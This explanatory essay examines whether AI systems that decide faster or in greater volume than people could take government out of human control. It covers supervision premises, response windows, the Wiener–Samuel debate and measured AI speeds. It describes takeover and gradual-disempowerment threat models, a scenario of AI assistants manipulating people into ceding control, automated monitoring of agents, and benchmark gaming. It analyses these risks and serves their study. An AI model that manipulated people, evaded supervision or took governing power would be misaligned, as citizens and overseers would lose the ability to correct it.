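# Could AI systems that decide faster than people take government out of human control?

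## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could take government out of human control because AI systems decide so fast, or in such numbers, that officials cannot supervise a government that uses them. Power over that government, they say, could therefore pass from people to machines. This argument is part of a wider debate about "loss of control" over AI. Experts disagree greatly about how likely such a loss is, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

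"Fast" can refer to decision latency or decision volume. Latency is the time a person or system takes from receiving information to acting on it, and volume is the number of decisions they make in a given time. A tax office with a thousand slow clerks has long latency and high volume, while a missile-defence computer has very short latency and may fire once a year. A supervisor has no time to step in when latency is short, and too little time for each case when volume is high.

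Many of the systems under discussion are AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal by taking many steps through software, with little or no human input between steps. The research institute Data & Society (2026) uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks an agent to do and what it does, and warns that a small mistake can spread quickly because agents act fast and across many systems at once. The argument also applies to simpler software. A program that stops a payment when two records disagree can act faster than the people responsible for it can respond.

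### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. AI systems will make government decisions faster, or in greater numbers, than people can examine (the speed premise).
2. No other form of supervision will make up for the missing examination (the supervision premise).
3. Governments will delegate the decisions anyway and will be unable to withdraw (the delegation premise).
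4. The result will depart from what people want (the divergence premise).

The argument holds only if all four premises are true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument a chance of about 24 per cent.

The supervision premise is hard to establish because it holds only if every alternative to reading each decision fails. An agency can test software before using it, check a sample of cases, hear appeals, or install a circuit breaker, which automatically halts a fast process when it crosses a preset limit. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) lists three stages at which people can exercise judgement: design, real-time monitoring, and audits after the decision. It also warns that merely adding a person to the process is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes,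 often because the organisation has set up the role badly or the person has too little control over the system. But even many failures of human review would not show that testing, sampling and automatic limits fail too.

The delegation premise combines two predictions, that governments will hand decisions over and that they cannot take them back. The second is harder to defend, since agencies do cancel software projects. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, suggest one way it could come true. An organisation that has bought an expensive system built around one set of goals may be reluctant to change those goals later because replacing the system costs so much. Loss of skill is another possible cause. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI. Reviewing takes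 expertise that comes from drafting, which the software now does. An agency in that position might keep the legal right to return to human decisions but have nobody left who could make them.

Discussions of speed often take the divergence premise for granted. Yet people already own software that far outperforms them at particular tasks, and AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes the objection that this does not generally seem to disempower them, even when the software makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will. The natural reply is that people know the software carries out their will because somebody can check. If nobody can, the software may depart from what people want for a long time before anyone notices. The divergence premise is therefore more worrying where the supervision premise is true, but this does not prove it, because software that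 nobody checks can still do what people want.

### Three claims of different strength

The claim that AI's speed could take government out of human control can mean any of three things, and people often use evidence for the mildest version to support the most alarming one.

The claim that people cannot check each decision requires only that AI systems decide faster than people. In a sense, it was true before computers, since no minister has ever read every tax assessment.

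The control claim is that people could lose effective control of parts of government even while officials keep formal authority. Formal authority is the legal right to decide or to overrule a decision. Effective control is the practical ability to notice, understand and change what a system does in time to matter. The claim depends on the supervision and delegation premises as well as the speed premise, and the divergence premise determines how much harm follows.

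The rule claim is that AI systems govern. This could happen through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over institutions as they hand work and decisions to AI in many small steps, without any seizure of power. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) quotes a scenario by the AI researcher Richard Ngo and his co-authors in which people delegate more and more important tasks to AI assistants, which may also manipulate them, until the assistants effectively control large corporations. It could also happen through takeover, in which AI systems take governing power against the will of the people who hold it.

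The phrase "loss of control" obscures the difference between the control claim and the rule claim. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A welfare ministry may have no one in control if nobody understands its software and nobody can trace its errors. Machine government would also require that the systems pursue something of their own, or at least that their outputs together determine what the state does. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a related distinction between "passive" loss of control and "active" loss, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. Passive loss is enough for the control claim, but a takeover is active by definition.

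People can have formal authority over a decision without effectively controlling it, under either of the usual arrangements for human supervision. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Even with a human in the loop, if cases arrive faster than the reviewer can read them, either a queue forms or the reviewer starts approving cases unread. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, makes approval more likely. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The World Economic Forum notes that regulators hold that an organisation cannot escape this rule through a token human review. The European Data Protection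 Supervisor (EDPS) also recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time.

People can also approve things without reviewing them when the process is slow. Chin and colleagues describe a case from May 2026, when Starbucks in South Korea launched a tumbler promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. The company's internal investigation traced the promotion's slogan to a generative AI tool. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval, but some reportedly signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan afterwards without submitting it for approval. None of this happened too fast for people to keep up, so a failed human review is not by itself evidence for the speed premise.

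### Control as a loop with a deadline

By Chin and colleagues' definition, a government is in control if it can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them when the outcome is not already certain. Following a tradition that goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, they treat achieving goals as a feedback process in which a system senses its surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again to see what its intervention changed.

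Their simplest example is a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. It cannot keep a room warm, even if the heater is powerful enough for any winter. They call this a lack of "temporal variety", meaning that the system cannot respond as often or as quickly as its surroundings change. High volume causes a different failure. An organisation that can easily answer one freedom-of-information request may miss every legal deadline when a thousand arrive at once.

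Control in this sense also depends on who has it and at what level. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without directing each sheep. Likewise, a ministry may be unable to follow individual decisions and still control its budget, eligibility rules and overall error rate. Showing that people cannot check each decision is therefore not enough to show that they have lost control.

This definition is so broad that Chin and colleagues themselves count missed trains and lost elections as losses of control, so showing that AI causes some loss of control in their sense shows rather little. Other definitions are narrower. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That describes a runaway system well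 but is a poor fit for a government that depends on AI, since a ministry might be able to switch off its software at any moment and still be unable to pay pensions the next morning without it. The ability to set and reach goals is therefore the better test for the control claim.

The feedback view gives the speed argument a condition that one can check case by case. The response window is the time between the start of a harmful course of action and the point after which nobody can undo the harm. Once a harmful action has begun, people can correct it only if:

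*time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < response window*

The time people need to understand a problem should be counted separately in the total response time. An alarm that sounds instantly does little good if staff then need a month to find out what went wrong. The military strategist John Boyd described decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) points out that the orienting step contains almost all the complexity in Boyd's original work, but that models tend to neglect it when they only distinguish between a human inside the loop and one outside it.

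Suppose an agency's software wrongly stops the benefits of 10,000 people one night. Staff notice after 21 days, then take four days to find the faulty rule, one to approve a correction and four to get the money out, which makes 30 days in all. The agency can repay every missed payment, even a year later, but the money may come too late to prevent an eviction. A tenant due to be evicted on day 45 would get it in time, but one who was already behind on rent and lost the flat on day 25 would not, even though staff had known since day 21 that something was wrong.

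The landlord and the court set that tenant's deadline, not the machine's speed. Speed increased the number of people exposed to the error. A clerk who misread the same rule and handled 40 files a day would have reached 600 people in the fifteen working days before anyone noticed, whereas the software reached all 10,000 in the first night. In other settings, the machine's own actions can shorten the time available to correct a mistake, for instance when automated systems react to one another. In routine administration, that time depends mostly on how reversible the harm is.

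Both sides of the inequality can be changed. An automatic alert for an unusual number of stopped payments might cut detection from 21 days to one and the whole correction to ten days, early enough for both tenants. A law requiring 30 days' notice before any benefit stops would instead lengthen the window. Neither measure requires anyone to read 10,000 files, which counts against the supervision premise in cases like this. But the alert would miss wrongly stopped payments if the total number stopped was normal, and the agency would then have to rely on appeals or sampling to find the error.

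The window also does not always close at a definite point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for cases where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification of incidents on the difference between "costly" and "impossible". For example, an agency can rehouse an evicted family at great expense, but it cannot bring back someone who died after losing their home.

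### Which kind of speed?

The fullest short statement of the argument from speed is *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, which Katja Grace wrote in 2024 with Nathan Young and Josh Hart for the wiki of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) The page is marked as incomplete, and its argument has four steps. First, advancing AI may produce very rapid changes. Second, faster changes reduce people's ability to exert meaningful control, because people need time to make choices that are better than random. Third, the pace could leave negligible room for human involvement. Fourth, a future that people have no continuing part in choosing is likely to be bad by human standards. The page compares this to the stopping distance of a car, which includes the distance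 covered before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes may not stop the car in time. In government, the legal power to switch a system off corresponds to the brakes.

AI Impacts distinguishes four senses of "speed". AI activity may be much faster than the human activity it replaces. New AI systems may arrive much faster than earlier technologies of similar impact did. AI may produce other technologies, such as weapons, unusually fast. And technological change may alter society faster than before.

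Fast action is enough for the checking claim to hold. So is high volume, which is not one of the four senses. In a related argument about machines that make better decisions than people, AI Impacts lists "number" and "copyability" as advantages of AI separate from speed.

The claim that AI could take government out of human control depends on more than how fast the systems decide. If AI systems changed slowly, an agency would have years to learn how its software fails and to build limits around it, even if the software settled each case in a millisecond. With rapid development, the agency loses that time, and an auditor may finish examining a system after the agency has replaced it. Rapid social change also weakens control if laws and staff training lag behind the work they are meant to govern.

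Fast action matters least to the rule claim. A system that took a week over every decision could govern if people gave it the power, while a very fast one could not if it lacked access to payments, records or weapons. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concentrates on the setting in which an AI system operates, the means of action available to it, and the permissions it holds. Fast development is more relevant because it shortens the time a government has to respond to early warnings. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, is the only writer whom AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists as having discussed the speed argument favourably. He worried about too little calendar time between the first "warning shots" and highly capable agents. His concern is about months and years, so it does not directly support claims about decisions made in milliseconds. Fast progress in weapons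 might add to the pressure on governments to delegate, but none of the three claims strictly requires it.

AI Impacts also lists five counterarguments, which become weaker or stronger when the subject is government rather than human survival. One is that the burden of proof should be high for an event as rare as the destruction of humanity. This hardly applies to the claim that a benefits office has lost control of its software. Another is that deliberate steering may not play a large part in whether civilisations survive. This is also weaker here, because elections and statutes are attempts at deliberate steering whatever their effect on survival. AI Impacts also says it is unclear that AI will accelerate progress much more than other technologies do. That matters for the claims about rapid development and rapid social change, but it does not affect the claim about checking.

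A more awkward objection is that the argument would justify worry about many technologies, so it doesn't help identify the dangerous ones. The telegraph and the computer, for example, also sped up government. Chin and colleagues give a partial answer in their discussion of war. They say that earlier tools changed what people could do, while AI also affects the choice of what to do. This answer holds only where governments actually leave that choice to the AI system.

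The objection most relevant to government is that AI will speed up detection and response as well as the problems themselves. The shorter AI Impacts list adds that the pace at which people can take part is not fixed. AI tools could shorten the time to detect a problem and perhaps the time to understand it, which would help the welfare agency a good deal. But officials would then rely on one system's account of another, and would need a way to check that account before the response window closed.

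## Who first made the argument, and how was it answered?

On 28 December 1948 the French newspaper *Le Monde* published a review of *Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener's book on control and communication in animals and machines, which had come out two months earlier. The reviewer was Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician. His article discussed the giant calculating machines built in the United States over the previous ten years, and its headline referred to a "machine à gouverner", a machine for governing. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that hardly any computer worthy of the name then existed anywhere, and certainly none in France.

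### A machine for governing

The speed of the new machines impressed Dubarle. In the full text, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), he writes that one of them could calculate a shell's path in thirty seconds, less time than the shell took to reach its target. A skilled human calculator needed at least two days. He thought similar machines might run a postal-cheque office and later perhaps a bank. A governing machine would collect information on production and markets, for example, combine it with the average psychology of the population and the measures open to the government, and predict what was most likely to happen next. Dubarle could even imagine a state apparatus that covered every political decision, in one country or for the whole planet.

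Dubarle thought this possible in theory because government resembles the games studied by the mathematician John von Neumann, in which the result of each player's choice depends on what the others do. But politics has many players and incomplete rules. Unlike the rules of chess, its rules change during play, because people react to each result and their reactions change what will work next. Dubarle's example was Harry Truman's victory in the US election a few weeks earlier, which the Gallup poll had failed to predict. He wrote that the rules could change very fast, perhaps so fast that people's reactions would make any mechanical handling of human affairs fruitless.

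Dubarle thought predictions could be stable enough to govern by under only two conditions. One was that most people knew so little about what was going on that informed players could exploit them, and perhaps deliberately keep them unaware. The other was that people were willing to leave decisions to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges. A state with a working machine would then be the best-informed player at every level. It could make anyone else choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan, without using any outside force.

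Dubarle feared a state with too much control over its citizens, not officials who had lost control of their machine. He had grown calmer by September 1950, when, according to Triclot, he told readers of the journal *Esprit* that the means for an effective scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener quoted the review at length but saw a different danger. He thought the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. But a person or group could use such machines to increase their control over everyone else, a worry still raised in discussions of AI-assisted coups. Political leaders might also manage populations through techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. Wiener thought both sides in the Cold War were already doing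 something like this, with groups of policymakers applying game theory mechanically.

The former civil-service student Lucien Kalfon returned to the subject of governing machines in *Le Monde* in 1980, in an article that Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint. He wrote that the average French person was by then on file two hundred times. Kalfon insisted that people always frame the questions a computer answers, so officials who hide behind the machine are giving up their freedom to choose. He also noted that cumbersome administration had often let people escape the rules, and that computers made this harder. Faster government can therefore weaken citizens' position even while officials remain fully in charge.

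Wiener thought people had been safe so far because machines could not yet take account of the vast range of probability in human affairs. In his view, machines could dominate only a society in which the differences between individuals had almost disappeared. Like Dubarle, he assumed that machines could govern only if people became predictable. The argument he published in 1960 does not need that assumption.

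### Wiener's argument about time

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that although people might in principle come to understand any machine they could build, this might take them longer than the machine took to do its work, and possibly years or generations. He was answering a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that a machine can only produce what someone put into it, so people can interfere with it or change its policy whenever they like.

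Wiener made an early form of the argument that people could lose control of machines that act faster than they do. He wrote that machines are far faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so they can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent. People may work out how a machine did its task only long after it has finished. They can still criticise the machine in theory, but their criticism comes too late to matter. To prevent a disaster, he argued, people's understanding would have to keep pace with the machine's performance.

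Wiener thought machines that learn made the problem worse. A simple draughts program gives fixed weights to factors such as captured pieces and mobility, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such programs could clearly outplay the people who had programmed them, and he concluded that their makers no longer had completely effective control over them.

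That conclusion uses the word "control" too loosely. The programmer could no longer foresee the program's moves, but it still made only legal ones, and somebody could switch off the computer. Wiener himself had distinguished a machine's preferences, which learning can change, from its constraints, such as the rules of chess when a designer builds them in permanently. Likewise, a ministry might no longer know how its software ranks applications, but a fixed ceiling could still limit what the software spends.

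Wiener's point about information is stronger. He argued that people need to know when to stop a machine as well as have a way to stop it. He compared people without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. If a machine handles data faster than people can follow, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

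One of Wiener's examples is a driver who hits a wall before he can react, much like the stopping-distance comparison that AI Impacts later made. Another is the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. The boy can see the flood, but Wiener wrote that if he had to search his master's library for the right charm, he might drown before he found it. A third example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner may go bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

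Wiener's driver has too little time to react and his apprentice too little time to find a remedy, while his factory owner does not know that anything is wrong. The factory is the weakest evidence that speed defeats supervision, because a monthly stock count would have saved the owner however fast the machines ran, whereas no report could have helped the driver. Wiener did not ask whether a government office is more like the car or the factory. The only act of state he examined was nuclear war, where he feared that a machine trained on war games might win on points while failing to preserve the nation.

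Wiener ended this part of the argument by warning that if a machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they had better be quite sure they have given the machine the purpose they really want. The argument therefore depends on the divergence premise as well as on speed. Wiener also thought that a mismatch of time scales causes trouble whichever side is faster. A scientist, for instance, takes part in a process so slow that he or she sees only a small stretch of it and can hardly judge whether it still serves human ends.

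In *God and Golem, Inc.*, which he finished in 1963, Wiener discussed possible safeguards. If a machine checks all the intermediate results itself and nobody can inspect its work until the end, people lose the chance to turn back in time. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car without a handle for taking over when it headed for a tree. As his own earlier example shows, the handle helps only if the driver sees the tree soon enough. For translation and medical diagnosis, he proposed involving human experts before the machine finished its answer. A translator, for example, could choose among several versions of each sentence.

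He was less hopeful about fail-safe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. He argued that they work against dangers people already understand but are of very little value against dangers nobody has recognised. The same objection applies to circuit breakers, because somebody has to choose the limit in advance. This objection is stronger for a new kind of war than for routine administration, where an agency knows from long experience many of the ways payments go wrong.

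### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written a draughts program that learned from its own games, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. His main argument, according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, was that a machine is not a genie and has no will. It outputs only what people put into it, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any "intentions" it appears to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel wrote that to believe otherwise is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

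Arthur Samuel's reply does address part of Wiener's article. Wiener had credited the draughts programs with originality and compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slave who came to dominate his Roman master. He wrote that as such machines improved, Samuel Butler's old forecast of machine dominance came closer. Arthur Samuel's denial is relevant for anyone who thinks machines could rule only if they had ambitions of their own.

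But it does not answer the argument about time. The broom has no intentions of its own and does exactly what the boy ordered. The bottle factory carries out its owner's program, which bankrupts the owner. Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions come from its programmer is compatible with both stories and even helps explain them.

A programmer can know a machine's rules without being able to work out all their consequences in time to act on them. Samuel knew the rules by which his program learned, yet according to Wiener, in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964), the program came to defeat Samuel systematically until he had learned more about the game. This makes it hard to extend Samuel's reasoning and conclude that, because everything a machine does follows from its instructions, a careful programmer could work out the consequences beforehand and nobody would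 need to intervene during the run. Even the rare malfunction that Samuel allowed for is harmless only if someone notices it soon enough.

Samuel held to his view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and wrote that there were problems people should in all justice delegate to machines. In comments for the editor of Wiener's collected works, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later fears as almost paranoid and largely unjustified. But the two men disagreed little about whether machines had a will of their own. In the same comments, Samuel quoted a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener had said that the machine's dangers were those of human stupidity, not of an independent will, and said this conclusion was still valid.

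Two decades without a disaster are evidence against predictions that one would come soon. They are weaker evidence against Wiener's argument, which concerns machines whose actions are fast, irrevocable and impossible to inspect in time, because few computers in 1981 had been given that sort of power. But Wiener never estimated how often those conditions would occur, so a government could not use his argument to decide which of its machines to worry about.

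Wiener put much of the blame on people. When U.S. News & World Report asked him about machines smarter than their makers, he said that being overtaken by them would be suicide, not assassination. He considered robots taking over the earth science fiction unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike". He blamed laziness, cowardice and the worship of gadgets, and in *God and Golem, Inc.* he added the wish to pass responsibility for a dangerous decision to a device that seems objective. None of these reasons for delegating decisions has to do with speed.

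People already disagreed about whether governments could refuse to delegate decisions to computers. Robert Fano, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told U.S. News & World Report that trying to stop computing was like trying to keep a river from reaching the sea, and that people should build dams to control the flow. Wiener agreed that nobody could undo the knowledge, but he said societies had held back advances before and did not have to use a new weapon as soon as they made it.

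### From fast machines to fast minds

In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted the supremacy of machines. He described them as evolving like species while people became ever more subservient to them. In his later novel *Erewhon*, as Wiener summarises it, machines that cannot act by themselves conquer mankind by using people as their organs. Butler contributed the idea that machines could rule through people's dependence on them, which would work just as well if the machines were slow.

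Alan Turing referred to *Erewhon* in his 1951 talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He expected thinking machines to outstrip human abilities before long, and their superior intelligence to lead to them taking control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, that machine intelligence could increase rapidly. He argued that a machine that surpassed every person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, resulting in an "intelligence explosion".

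In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. One of his examples is a simulated human brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one. In the hour a minister spent on a decision, such a system could do the equivalent of nearly fourteen months of human thinking.

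Wiener's machines were fast only within a narrow task. They caused harm by carrying out a badly chosen purpose before anyone noticed, and a payments program could do the same today. Bostrom's system could also use its extra time to work out how its supervisors would respond and prepare for it, which makes it much more relevant to the claim that AI could govern. But this argument assumes far more, because the system must match people at everything before its speed gives it this advantage. Bostrom separately described "collective superintelligence", in which many lesser intellects together far outperform any existing one.

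He also noted that the physical world would seem very slow to a fast mind, which would therefore prefer to work with digital objects. Much of government, but not all, consists of documents and records. A speed superintelligence might draft a regulation in a second but would still have to wait out a twelve-week public consultation, unless officials agreed to skip it.

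## How fast do AI systems decide, compared with people?

The AI systems that could discuss a policy question in 2026 are much slower than the fast mind Bostrom imagined. Some software acts within millionths of a second, but it follows narrow rules and could not discuss anything.

### Measured times

The shortest times come from stock exchanges. When news moves the price of a share, trading programs race to buy or sell at the old price before whoever offered it can cancel. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, identified these races from exchange messages, which include the failed attempts that ordinary trading data leave out. They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large companies listed in London. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, which shows how small a lead can decide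 the winner but doesn't measure how long a program took to react.

A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and much longer to read a paragraph. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average.

Language models, which power chatbots and most AI agents, produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published speeds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the low-effort setting, Astra took 2.46 seconds to produce the first token of its answer, including any "thinking" time. Astra's fastest setting produced 54 tokens a second. At low effort, a 500-token answer, or about 375 words, would therefore take at least about 12 seconds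 to produce, while an average reader would need about 95 seconds to read it.

An agent takes longer because it repeatedly calls on a language model, uses other software and reads the results. The AI company Anthropic studied how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works without a person stepping in. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces the main findings, from February 2026. In the longest-running sessions, Claude Code worked for over 45 minutes before stopping, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. Anthropic thought better models were not the only reason, because the increase was smooth across model releases.

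Public bodies often make decisions on a schedule. The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee has eight scheduled meetings a year, and the US Supreme Court normally decides a case by the end of the term in which it hears the arguments. Members of both bodies deliberate for only part of the time before each decision.

| What happens | How long it takes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trading programs race to use an out-of-date price | 5–10 millionths of a second | Aquilina and colleagues |
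| A person presses a button when a light comes on | About 0.25 seconds | Standard laboratory figure |
| GPT-6 Astra starts its answer at low effort | 2.46 seconds | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra finishes a 500-token answer at low effort | At least 12 seconds | Calculated from Artificial Analysis |
| A person reads that answer once | About 95 seconds | Calculated from Brysbaert |
| Claude Code works before stopping, in its longest sessions | Over 45 minutes | CFA UK |
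| The Federal Reserve's committee waits for its next scheduled meeting | Six to seven weeks on average | Committee calendar |
| The US Supreme Court decides a case after hearing it | Up to about nine months | Court calendar |

### Why the fastest systems follow narrow rules

A trading program can respond so quickly because its designers have already decided what should trigger an order. The program only has to compare a few numbers and send a message. People's fastest reactions also depend on preparation. Someone who has to work out what the light means will take much longer than a quarter of a second.

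A language model writes an answer by calculating how likely each possible token is to come next, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. At 54 tokens a second, each token takes about 19 thousandths of a second, long enough for nearly 2,000 trading races of ten millionths of a second each. Many models also write out pages of working before they answer. Developers let customers choose how much of this work a model does, which affects both speed and quality. Artificial Analysis compared five Astra settings and found that the low-effort one started answering soonest, but the maximum-effort one scored highest on tests of ability.

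Some language models are much faster. Mercury 2, from the company Inception, drafts many tokens at once and then refines them. AI := Driven (2026), a website that tracks AI models, reports that Artificial Analysis measured Mercury 2 at about 655 tokens a second, compared with the 1,009 that Inception claims. But it is less capable than the leading models, and at the measured speed it would still need about three-quarters of a second to write 500 tokens.

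Governments already use software that applies rules in millionths of a second, for example to check whether an applicant's income is below a limit. But legislators or officials made the important decision when they set the limit. The speed of the calculation doesn't help the applicant if the letter with the result goes out the next morning.

Very fast decisions matter when the state faces a fast opponent or a fast physical process. Software might have to block an attack on a government network, or disconnect a faulty power line before the fault damages other equipment. Here too, people usually choose the response in advance. Light travels only about three kilometres in ten millionths of a second, so a system that has to consult a database in another city cannot decide that fast.

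Deciding an asylum claim means reading the applicant's statement, comparing it with reports about the country, judging whether it is credible and giving reasons. Software that could attempt this would take seconds to hours. No existing system has both the abilities of a language model and the speed of a trading program. People who warn that governments will hand such judgements to machines that decide in microseconds are combining the two.

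### How far ahead of a reader?

Even slower language models can write faster than people read. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a model that produces 100 tokens a second writes about 4,500 words a minute, about 19 times as fast as Brysbaert's average reader reads. Mercury 2 writes more than 120 times as fast as that person reads. Astra, at 54 tokens a second, writes about ten times as fast, so it would take about ten people reading constantly to keep up with one continuous stream of its text.

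These ratios overstate the gap because agents spend part of their time waiting for other software, and because a supervisor may need to read only the final answer, not all the working behind it. They also understate the gap, because checking an answer takes more than reading it once. The supervisor may have to open the applicant's file and look up the law.

### More copies, more decisions

An organisation can make more decisions by running many copies of an agent at once, even if no copy gets faster. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on the agents that do its research and engineering. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 of these agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month.

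If those 30,000 agents made all of the billion decisions and no others, they made about 370 a second between them, but each agent made only one every 80 seconds. The agent and decision counts may not cover exactly the same agents, so the pace per agent is a rough estimate. A person can read about 300 words in 80 seconds, so one person might well keep up with one agent. At one person per agent, watching all 30,000 around the clock would take about 126,000 people working 40 hours a week.

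Anthropic uses software for nearly all of this monitoring. An automated monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before it takes effect, and people review about 50 of the most serious cases a week. A delay of a few seconds on each order would make a trading program too slow to compete, but it evidently matters little for research agents.

Another Anthropic experiment shows how easily people can mistake the volume of work for speed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company said in April 2026 that nine agents working in parallel on an AI safety research problem had closed 97 per cent of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in a week. But the agents spent a total of 800 hours on the problem, while two people working an ordinary week would have spent about 80. If the agents shared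 the work equally and ran without a break, each finished in just under four days. Much of their lead may have come from their number and from working through the night.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the people's total working time. These figures measure hours, not how much useful work the agents did.

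Running many copies costs money. OpenAI reports that its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. A government might pay much less for simple cases. Artificial Analysis put the average cost of its test tasks at $0.82 each for Astra's low-effort setting, so a million would cost $820,000. Deciding a benefit claim may cost more or less than a test task, but at a similar price a ministry could afford far more decisions than its staff could read.

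### What METR's time horizon measures

A well-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that an agent can complete with a given probability. People often misread it as a measure of how long agents can work.

METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that shows how their chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. One task, which Understanding AI describes, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for graphics processors. It takes human programmers about eight hours.

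AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent with a two-hour time horizon therefore usually needs less than two hours for a task that takes a person two hours. Agents are faster largely because they take fewer steps, often writing a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly. METR does not publish exact times because they vary so much with the company running the model and how the agent is set up.

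Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, blurs the distinction between how long an AI system works and how long a person would need for the same task. It says METR found that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, but the 16 hours are the time a person would need. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons longer than that.

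A government also doesn't need agents with long time horizons to make many decisions. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The same would be true of a thousand housing claims. A long horizon would matter more if a ministry wanted an agent to draft a new housing policy, because each choice affects the next.

The estimates are also imprecise. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the main developers of the measure estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* argues that just 14 test tasks dominated discussion of AI in 2025, and that AI companies could train for them, even by accident, because their topics are public. The METR note acknowledges that the shortage of tasks longer than two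 hours was becoming a problem.

Results from software do not fully apply to office work either. According to the same note, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when an agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Many public offices have old software that staff can use only through its screens, so an agent that programs well might still struggle to update a tenant's address.

### Fast and wrong

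A 50 per cent chance of success is far too low for deciding pensions. METR says in its note that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent, a system that settled 10,000 pension cases in a night would still get 200 wrong. METR does not publish time horizons for 99 per cent reliability. It estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

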